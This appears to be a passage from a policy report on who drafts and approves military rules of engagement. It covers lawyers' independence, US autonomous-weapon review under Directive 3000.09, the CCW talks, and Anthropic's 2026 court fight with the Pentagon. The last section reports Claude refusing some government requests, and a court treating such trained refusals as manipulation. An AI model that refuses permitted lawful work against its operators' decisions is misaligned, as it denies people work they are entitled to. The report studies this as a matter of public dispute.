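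The commission's findings don't support blaming the deaths on the rules. It believed the bomb would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had gone off in the road, some 330 feet (100 metres) from the building. It also blamed poor intelligence and the concentration of so many troops in one place. Martins explicitly warns against concluding that better ROE would have prevented the disaster. Beirut is good evidence that conflicting instructions slow sentries down, but we can infer little from it about how many lives a clearer card would have saved.

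A reviewer who read only the White Card would have missed the contradiction, because the decision about magazines wasn't on it. A reviewer can find such contradictions by collecting every instruction that applies to one sentry at one post, including spoken ones, and checking whether a person could obey all of them at once.

### Each headquarters adds a restriction

Martins counted up to nine levels of command below the Joint Chiefs that might expand on the rules before they reached a soldier, with the lowest levels passing them on by word of mouth. An officer at any level who fears breaching a limit has a reason to add a safety margin, and nobody further down can remove it.

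Suppose the top headquarters forbids artillery fire within 300 metres of an occupied house, except in self-defence. The division makes it 400 metres to allow for map errors. A battalion makes it 500 and requires its commander's personal approval for anything closer. The restricted area around each house is now almost three times as large, although nobody at the top headquarters decided to enlarge it.

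The usual real example is Afghanistan. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, issued a tactical directive to reduce civilian casualties, in particular by limiting air strikes on residential compounds. On 8 September, more than 50 fighters ambushed an Afghan patrol and its American advisers as they entered the village of Ganjgal to meet elders. Amore (2013), who had led an Army platoon in Iraq, uses the battle to argue in *Rules of Engagement*, a *National Security Law Journal* article, that commanders should never limit civilian casualties at the expense of their own troops' right to defend themselves.

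The ambush cut off four Americans. One of them, First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, radioed for artillery. Dakota Meyer, a marine who later received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, recalled that the operations centre refused because the target was too close to the village. After Johnson fell silent, Captain Will Swenson called for fire nine or ten more times. The first helicopters took about 45 minutes to arrive, and all four trapped men died.

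Colonel Richard Hooker, who investigated for the Army, found that the sergeant on the fire-support desk and an Air Force controller had both tried to help early on, and that higher echelons overruled them. He judged the battalion's leaders "inadequate and ineffective", and two officers received reprimands. One of them said he hadn't felt constrained by the ROE, but Hooker found that leaders clearly perceived such constraints, both during the battle and afterwards.

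This shows that people in command posts refused fire that others thought they were entitled to, at a time when people generally believed the rules were very tight. It doesn't prove that a lower headquarters had written extra limits into McChrystal's directive. But such a belief can restrict a force as much as an order does, without anyone having approved the restriction.

General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, evidently thought that added restrictions were a problem. His revised directive that August barred subordinate commanders from tightening the guidance without his approval. Amore prefers this approach, but it means that a local commander who knows a clinic has just opened beside the road must ask before making a stricter rule for it.

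To find this fault, the reviewer traces each restriction to the headquarters that added it and asks for the reason. A restriction that nobody will take responsibility for should probably be removed. The reviewer can also ask whoever is on the fire-support desk overnight which requests they would refuse, and compare the answer with what the general thinks the rules are.

### The commander has no independent lawyer

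Drafting can go wrong when operations staffs leave too much of it to the lawyer, or when a commander excludes the lawyer. A lawyer who is free to object can stop an unlawful rule while it is still a draft, but one who fears dismissal may keep quiet, and the person who signs the rules may never hear an objection.

The American rules on detainees after 2001 are a documented case of drafting gone wrong, although they covered detention and interrogation rather than opening fire. Military lawyers warned against practices that others later judged to be torture, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, and supporters of a reform argued that such advice wasn't reaching the top of the government. Belcher writes that the State Department's legal adviser also failed to reverse a decision to deny captured fighters prisoner-of-war protections.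 In December 2002 the Secretary of Defense approved a list of interrogation techniques, then withdrew the approval the next month for further review. Belcher argues that unclear rules for soldiers contributed to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

Lawyers were involved in those decisions throughout, so a lawyer's name on the file is no proof of independent advice. Kippen makes a similar point about Australian special forces in Afghanistan. An official inquiry found evidence of 39 murders of civilians and prisoners, and he writes that legal advisers were complicit in the cover-ups. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent the lawyers in tactical units from acting as a bulwark against misuse of the military. ("JAG" is the usual abbreviation for a judge advocate.)

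A reviewer should therefore look for written legal advice that predates the signature, and for any objections. If there were objections, the file should show that the approver saw them and why the approver overruled them. If there were none to a difficult set of rules, the reviewer may want to ask the lawyer about that in private.

### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the most senior lawyers in each service. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, as *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), a Military.com report, explains, though many accounts count three dismissals. Hegseth said he didn't think the lawyers were well suited to their posts and didn't want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

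Federal law forbids anyone in the Department of Defense from interfering with a judge advocate general's ability to give independent legal advice. Senator Mazie Hirono and her co-signatories wrote to Hegseth that the dismissals appeared to violate this law. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force, said an administration may choose leaders who will carry out its policies, provided the policies are legal.

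There is a serious case that lawyers had gained too much influence over the use of force. In 2015 David French, a former Army lawyer, wrote that the rules at the time had taken combat decisions away from experienced soldiers and given them to much less experienced lawyers. Charles Pede, a former judge advocate general of the Army, warned in 2021 that commanders and lawyers had learned their jobs under the tight rules of counterterrorism, and he worried about the gap between those policies and what the law of war allows. One legal adviser told the researcher Craig Jones that he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

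Dunlap replies that lawyers only advise on ROE, and that the Secretary of Defense and ultimately the President are responsible for them. He is right about formal authority, but he overlooks the staffs that have the lawyer draft the rules. French himself wrote after the dismissals that removing lawyers doesn't change the rules and can make the advice worse. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Military Times that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers obstructed rapid battlefield decisions (*Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026).

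Pede's argument, the strongest of these, is mainly about policy. A secretary who finds the rules too strict can approve looser ones within the law and keep the lawyers. Kippen and Martins both answer the complaint that lawyers write too much of the text by saying that commanders and operations officers should do their share of the drafting.

### Reassignments and reviews in 2026

The administration has also been using military lawyers for civilian work. In September 2025 it authorised up to about 600 of them to serve as temporary immigration judges, to reduce a backlog of cases. Associated Press' *Trump administration taps Army Reserve and National Guard for temporary immigration judges* put the expected Army Reserve contingent at roughly 100, and the services were asking for volunteers. In early 2026 the reassignments spread to federal prosecutors' offices. The New Republic's *Military Lawyers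 Forced to Work After Mass Resignations in Minnesota* reported that Hegseth asked for a pool of 40 lawyers, 25 of them for Minneapolis.

On 11 March, Hegseth ordered a review of the military's legal offices. In his memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), he complains of duplicated work, unclear responsibilities, and military lawyers doing jobs that civilians could do. The memo leaves operational law and the law of armed conflict with the judge advocates, and requires any changes to preserve their independence under the law. Hegseth said in a video about the review that commanders need "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice", according to Olay's report for the Pentagon's news service, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (2026).

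Critics doubted that this was the real purpose. An unnamed official told Defense One, in *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), that the review was probably a way to shift legal decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. The memo's division of work, at least as written, counts against that suspicion. Another critic, quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), thought the review was intended to thin out the ranks. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate, partly agreed with Hegseth. He wanted clearer lines between general counsels and judge advocates, and hoped the services would keep their judge advocates and move them closer to commanders.

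Staffing figures that Defense One obtained, which predate the review, don't show a purge of uniformed lawyers. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236 of them, about nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from roughly 1,000. The Army gave no figures. But civilian staff in the Navy's legal corps had fallen from about 700 to about 550, so its uniformed lawyers may well have had more work. Lepper asked why Hegseth kept lending military lawyers to the Justice Department if he was so concerned about letting them do their jobs. The lending is hard to reconcile with the memo, which cites a shortage of judge advocates for combat work.

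The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes. Just Security's *Armed Forces Need Military Justice Review Panel* noted that the 45-day deadline had passed with no public results. In May, Hegseth announced another review, by a panel under the department's general counsel. This panel reports to him, whereas an earlier independent panel that he had disbanded reported to Congress.

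The dismissals and reassignments are documented, but their feared effect on ROE hasn't been shown. Former military lawyers say that proper legal guardrails would have prevented many of the administration's actions, including strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean. But they haven't identified a rule that a commander drafted without proper advice because of these changes. Since the rules are secret, such a rule could exist for years before outsiders learned of it.

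A House committee rejected a proposal to keep military lawyers out of civilian cases with no direct military connection. According to Novelly (2026), in *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work*, members disagreed about whether reassigning lawyers to such cases served homeland security or pulled them away from their main job. A Senate committee instead asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study how the services chose and trained the reassigned lawyers and how their absence affected military readiness. Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026) gives the deadline as 16 April 2027.

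## Assigning responsibility for an autonomous weapon's rules

Military staffs write rules of engagement (ROE) once they have a mission. An autonomous weapon needs some of its rules years earlier, while engineers are still designing it and nobody knows where it will be used. So a government has to decide in advance which offices write those rules and which officials approve them.

The most detailed public document on assigning responsibility for an autonomous weapon's rules is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre's working group at the Pentagon drafted the 2012 version. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy produced the 2023 revision, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the revision changed little of substance.

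One argument for revising the Pentagon's 2012 autonomous weapons policy was administrative. Rules that assign duties by job title go out of date when an organisation restructures, and the policy gave duties to an under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. The Pentagon had split that post between two new under secretaries by the time the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

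### Who does what

| Office | What it writes or sets | What it checks or approves |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Guidance on applying the directive | Both senior approvals |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Standards for developmental testing; testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI | The approval before development |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Purchasing guidance, including how to record that a weapon is exempt | The approval before fielding |
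| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Guidance on testing AI; with the research office, testable requirements for the Pentagon's AI principles | AI and cybersecurity in weapons, on which the officer advises the Secretary |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding | Whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards |
| General Counsel | Guidance on significant legal issues | The legal review of weapons that need senior approval, jointly with others |
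| Armed services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies | The weapon's design, doctrine, unit procedures and training | Operators' training; the services also arrange the legal review |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Joint doctrine and policy | Military requirements |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Nothing | Both senior approvals |
| Combatant commanders | Mission plans that include the weapon | That their forces use it as approved and under the applicable ROE |

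The armed services write most of an autonomous weapon's rules. The offices in Washington mainly set standards for the services' work and decide whether it meets them. This separates the drafter from the approver, which doesn't always happen when staffs write rules of engagement.

But the scheme needs people to fill its posts. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer must help turn that strategy into testable requirements. In February 2026 the officer's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten positions, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work had no charter and didn't meet from late 2024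 until August 2025. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican congressman Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which has also placed the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In the directive, the AI officer collaborates with the Under Secretary and advises the Secretary of Defense on AI in weapons. The officer may find it harder to tell the Secretary that a weapon's AI isn't ready if the Under Secretary, now the officer's boss, has already approved its development.

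The organisation chart may soon change again. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive has no entry for this command.

### Two rounds of approval

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three officials at each of two stages, before formal development and before fielding, which means making it available for real operations. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. A working group with members from the main offices in the table supports these officials.

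For most smaller programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, so engineers may have made some basic choices about how the weapon picks targets before the three officials see it.

At this point the officials have to verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, and that the weapon can operate only within the intended area and time. They also check that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that isn't a target. They need a test plan and a preliminary legal review as well.

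Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, reviewers require evidence that it has been tested in realistic conditions, including ways an enemy might try to confuse it, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data or the way crews use it, and the full legal review must be complete.

The doctrine, unit procedures and training also have to be ready. In effect, the officials approve a weapon together with its instructions, and a combatant commander who later uses it has to keep to both. This is a strength of the American system, because a reviewer who saw only the hardware couldn't tell whether the crew would know when to switch it off.

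But the officials must also judge whether crews can follow any ROE that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". They can consult the standing rules, but not the rules for a mission that doesn't exist yet, which may depend on local details such as where fishing boats go.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause doesn't cover the services' separate duties to test the weapon and arrange a legal review. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a measure that would require the Secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and the expected duration.

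Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are, or even whether they have ever rejected a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the three officials' approval:

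- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Exempt weapons, other than semi-autonomous ones, must also be intended for use against "materiel", meaning equipment. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and their designers must leave room for human judgment. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles at all.

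The defensive exemptions have a sensible basis. An object flying at a warship at twice the speed of sound is unlikely to be civilian, a crew member can stop the gun, and navies have decades of experience with these guns.

An exemption depends on how a service intends to use the weapon, but the directive names nobody to rule on whether the weapon qualifies. The acquisition office only has to make sure that the purchasing guidance requires somebody to document the decision. Since the services submit the weapons that need approval, they presumably make the first judgment. The working group will advise them if they ask.

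Suppose the US Navy wants an armed robot boat to help protect an oil terminal against motorboats full of explosives, with a sailor watching who can stop it firing. This seems to fit the directive's exemption from under-secretary review for the supervised defence of a staffed base against "materiel". The directive takes its definition of that word from a Pentagon dictionary and doesn't settle whether it covers a motorboat with someone at the helm. If the Navy decides that it does, no under secretary has to review the robot boat. If the Navy then sends the boat out to hunt smugglers, the exemption no longer applies, and the combatant commander is responsible for noticing that.

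### When a change needs a new review

An approval covers the weapon and the use that officials considered. A modified version must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or possible enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. Adding an autonomous mode to an ordinary weapon also requires a senior review, unless an exemption applies.

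Here is how this might work for a drone that the officials have approved for finding and attacking air-defence radars in open desert:

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| A commander halves the search area | No, because this only narrows an approved use |
| The enemy sets out decoy radars, and engineers retrain the software to ignore them | Perhaps, since both the algorithm and the countermeasures have changed |
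| The service wants it to attack supply trucks | Almost certainly, because the targets are different |
| Headquarters wants to use it over a city | Almost certainly, because the environment is different |

(The drone is invented, and the answers are a reading of the directive's text, not Pentagon rulings.)

The decoy case is the hard one, and probably common. It depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, and again the directive doesn't name the person who decides. A service at war has a reason to call the retraining minor, because it would otherwise need two more rounds of approval while the enemy improves its decoys. Even a minor software change made after the first operational tests needs further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. But a tester can confirm that the drone stays within its boundary without asking whether anyone should have approved the new behaviour.

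### The job that nobody has

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet it by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, if senior officials accept that this is enough judgment. Many people think the directive requires a person to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025), who ran the office that receives the applications for senior approval, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing this rule, which doesn't exist.

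American officials have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing, reasonably, that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for a drone searching a town would make a ship's missile defences useless.

The lack of anyone to turn ROE into operating parameters is harder to defend. Under the frigate's rule, high speed and a failure to respond to warnings could help to show hostile intent, and an officer of the watch can interpret those terms. For the robot boat, somebody has to decide whether "high speed" means 20 knots or 25, and how many seconds without a reply count as a failure to respond.

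The directive gives several people a duty close to this one. The Navy designs the boat and writes its procedures, so its engineers might set the speed years beforehand. The combatant commander has to fit the boat into mission plans, so a planner might choose the speed the week before. The operator has to follow the rules of engagement, and might enter it on the night of the mission. Each could reasonably believe that one of the others had done it. A lawyer may not see the number, because the required legal review covers buying or modifying a weapon, and choosing a setting may not count as either.

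The Pentagon could add one line to a form requiring each service to name someone responsible for each weapon's rules, and the three officials could refuse to approve fielding until the service had done so. Naming one office for every weapon would be a mistake, because an engineer may be the right person for a missile-defence gun but probably isn't for the boat.

### The update due in September 2026

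The Pentagon has had an opportunity to fix this. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards.

The President gave few instructions about the content of the update. It must keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and fit the rest of the memorandum, which calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the drafters have no explicit order to keep or drop the phrase. It also doesn't specify who should write a weapon's parameters.

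Washington Post reporters found that a revision was under way. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on the Post. None appears to have become public by early December.

The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the President told the Secretary to issue an update but didn't mention publishing it. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, but it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling anyone outside. The 2023 text is the latest version of the directive that outsiders can read, and they can't be sure it is still in force.

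NDTV reported that the targeting doctrine says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI. The doctrine doesn't include any such guidelines, which leaves the hard job of drafting them to another document.

### Whether the directive should cover targeting software

Much of the debate about the update is over how to define "autonomous weapon system." Tan wants the Pentagon to update its terms without overhauling them. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to extend the definition to the software that commands drones and other weapons.

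Bondar and Mande start from the test in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which concerns what is left for the operator to do, not what the system is made of. People nevertheless apply it to the drone or missile itself. Bondar and Mande expect that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike will soon meet the same test. They argue that if the Pentagon keeps looking only at the munition, it will overlook where the decision to kill is made.

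The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't require any office in the table to review targeting AI that is separate from a weapon. The Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. If software like this could choose targets and order drones to attack them, it would need both rounds of approval under the wider definition.

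The paper is right in its main argument that a service shouldn't be able to escape review by moving the same decision from a drone to a server. But it describes the new boundary in two ways. Its formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets on its own. It also says the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far broader. That would include a program that only ranks targets for an officer to approve, and perhaps one that sorts drone footage. Three senior officials can't review every update to all of these programs.

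They also cite NSPM-11 to support their reading, because it places accountability at every level of command. But that passage is about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, so we can't infer much from it about weapons.

The narrower definition is better for the senior reviews, but it would still leave today's targeting AI unreviewed. Somebody should have to write and check the rules that AI uses to rank targets, though probably not the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

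### Britain's approach

The British Ministry of Defence's main AI rulebook, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across defence, in offices as well as in weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for making sure that part follows the rulebook. Since 2022, British policy has also called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets.

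The advantage is that the rules cover targeting software even though it isn't a weapon. A British official worried about a system also has a particular person to call. But answering for an organisation's use of AI is a different job from turning one commander's rules of engagement into a speed limit for one boat, and an officer responsible for hundreds of systems is unlikely to do the latter personally.

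### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have also been negotiating common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so whoever drafts the text has to satisfy every government in the group.

The group's Dutch chair did the drafting for most of the past three years. He explains in a United Nations transcript that he proposed a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he then revised between sessions after informal consultations. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

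The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. It listed measures that states should take to ensure this, the first of which was to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command. A treaty can oblige a state to put somebody in charge, but it normally leaves the state to decide who.

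Small changes of wording could affect who counts as responsible. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair replaced "user" with "operator" in one revision. A general who orders a weapon into action might be its user without operating it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed a paragraph stating that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and wanted it tied to meaningful human control.

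At the March 2026 session, the United States proposed replacing the word "control" with "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Many delegations objected. Good faith is a test of a person's state of mind, and a commander can act in good faith without understanding what a weapon is about to do.

The chair lost control of the draft on the last day of the September session, when American and Russian diplomats rewrote large parts of it in a meeting closed to observers, with the UN's cameras off. They cut a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. 谭 relays a Washington Post account that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

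Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other losses, including references to design and development, to ethics, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had already asked the group to restore a deleted sentence requiring states to ensure those qualities. The final report did keep the principle that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

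The American position seems odd given Directive 3000.09, which requires reliable AI and technology that Pentagon staff can audit and explain. A likely reason is that a government can rewrite its own directive or waive parts of it, but can't do that to a treaty. The loss of "design and development" matters most for drafting, because engineers set a weapon's parameters at that stage.

The CCW's members met again in November to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but in the early hours of 21 November the members agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of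 the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The expert group must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

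## Limits written into contracts by AI suppliers

A company that sells AI to an armed force can set limits on its use by refusing to sell without them. It can do this much sooner than the diplomats in Geneva, who have two years to develop their instrument on autonomous weapons. The people who write the company's terms are then drafting operating rules, probably without ever meeting those who will work under them.

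### How a company writes a rule

The simplest way for an AI supplier to limit how its product is used is a *usage policy*, a list of things customers may not do with it. A large customer can negotiate the limits, which then become clauses in its contract. The supplier can also train its model to refuse certain requests, or change the model's behaviour by supplying a new version.

In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which made it clearer what these methods can achieve. The case centered on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and Claude Gov, the version for national security users. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the limits on both worked.

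| Method | What it can stop | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract clause | Nothing directly, though the company can complain, sue or stop selling | The companies and officials who agreed to it |
| Trained refusal | A particular request, when somebody makes it | Testers, if they try that request; otherwise the operator, on being refused |
| Monitoring software | Harmful activity, on the commercial Claude; nothing on Claude Gov, where it only records risk scores | On Claude Gov, not Anthropic |
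| New version | Anything the old version would do, once the customer installs the new one | Testers who compare the two |

The contractors whose platforms carried Claude agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy, but an officer using one of those platforms may never have read it. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was obeying the policy. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

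The supplier also could not patch a delivered model like ordinary software. It had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before anyone used it in operations. The Pentagon could reject a new version, but it would then have to keep the old one or find another supplier.

Other governments face the same question about updates. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. The Polish defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the armed forces and Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter, points out that this arrangement doesn't settle who writes and updates the software.

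### The two uses Anthropic wanted excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

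In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

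Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, it was a bad proposal, because such calls can take too long. The crew of the frigate at the oil terminal had no time to phone a commander ashore, and calling a company in California would have taken at least as long. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

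On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon and Anthropic also fell out over Claude's use in a real operation. An Anthropic executive had remarked on it to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, and Michael took the remark as questioning whether the use was proper. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but officials had begun to doubt whether they could depend on Claude.

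On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, but Amodei refused the demand.

On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

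### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company had a back door into delivered models. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

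The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applies a law that covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. It also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI.

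The majority relied partly on past refusals. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. The California order adds a case from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem.

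The two courts appear to disagree about what Anthropic could do, but their findings differ in scope. Lin, who was mainly concerned with models already delivered, found that the company couldn't enforce its military usage policy by technical means. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also counted restrictions trained into a model before delivery, wrote for the Washington majority that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Testing should catch some unwanted refusals trained into a model, but nobody can test every request a military staff might make in a war.

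Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation.

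Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That conflicts with RedState's account of the ruling, which lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

### What other suppliers accepted

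At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Neither man is a reliable guide to what the other companies signed, because Hegseth was pressuring a supplier and Amodei was describing a competitor.

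Hegseth's January order is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from AI suppliers. A company that signed an AI contract after the order should have had to accept "any lawful use". Such a contract could still provide for safety features in the software, but it probably could not also forbid specific lawful uses. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the policy and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

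### What NSPM-11 requires of companies

In June 2026 the White House extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies through NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

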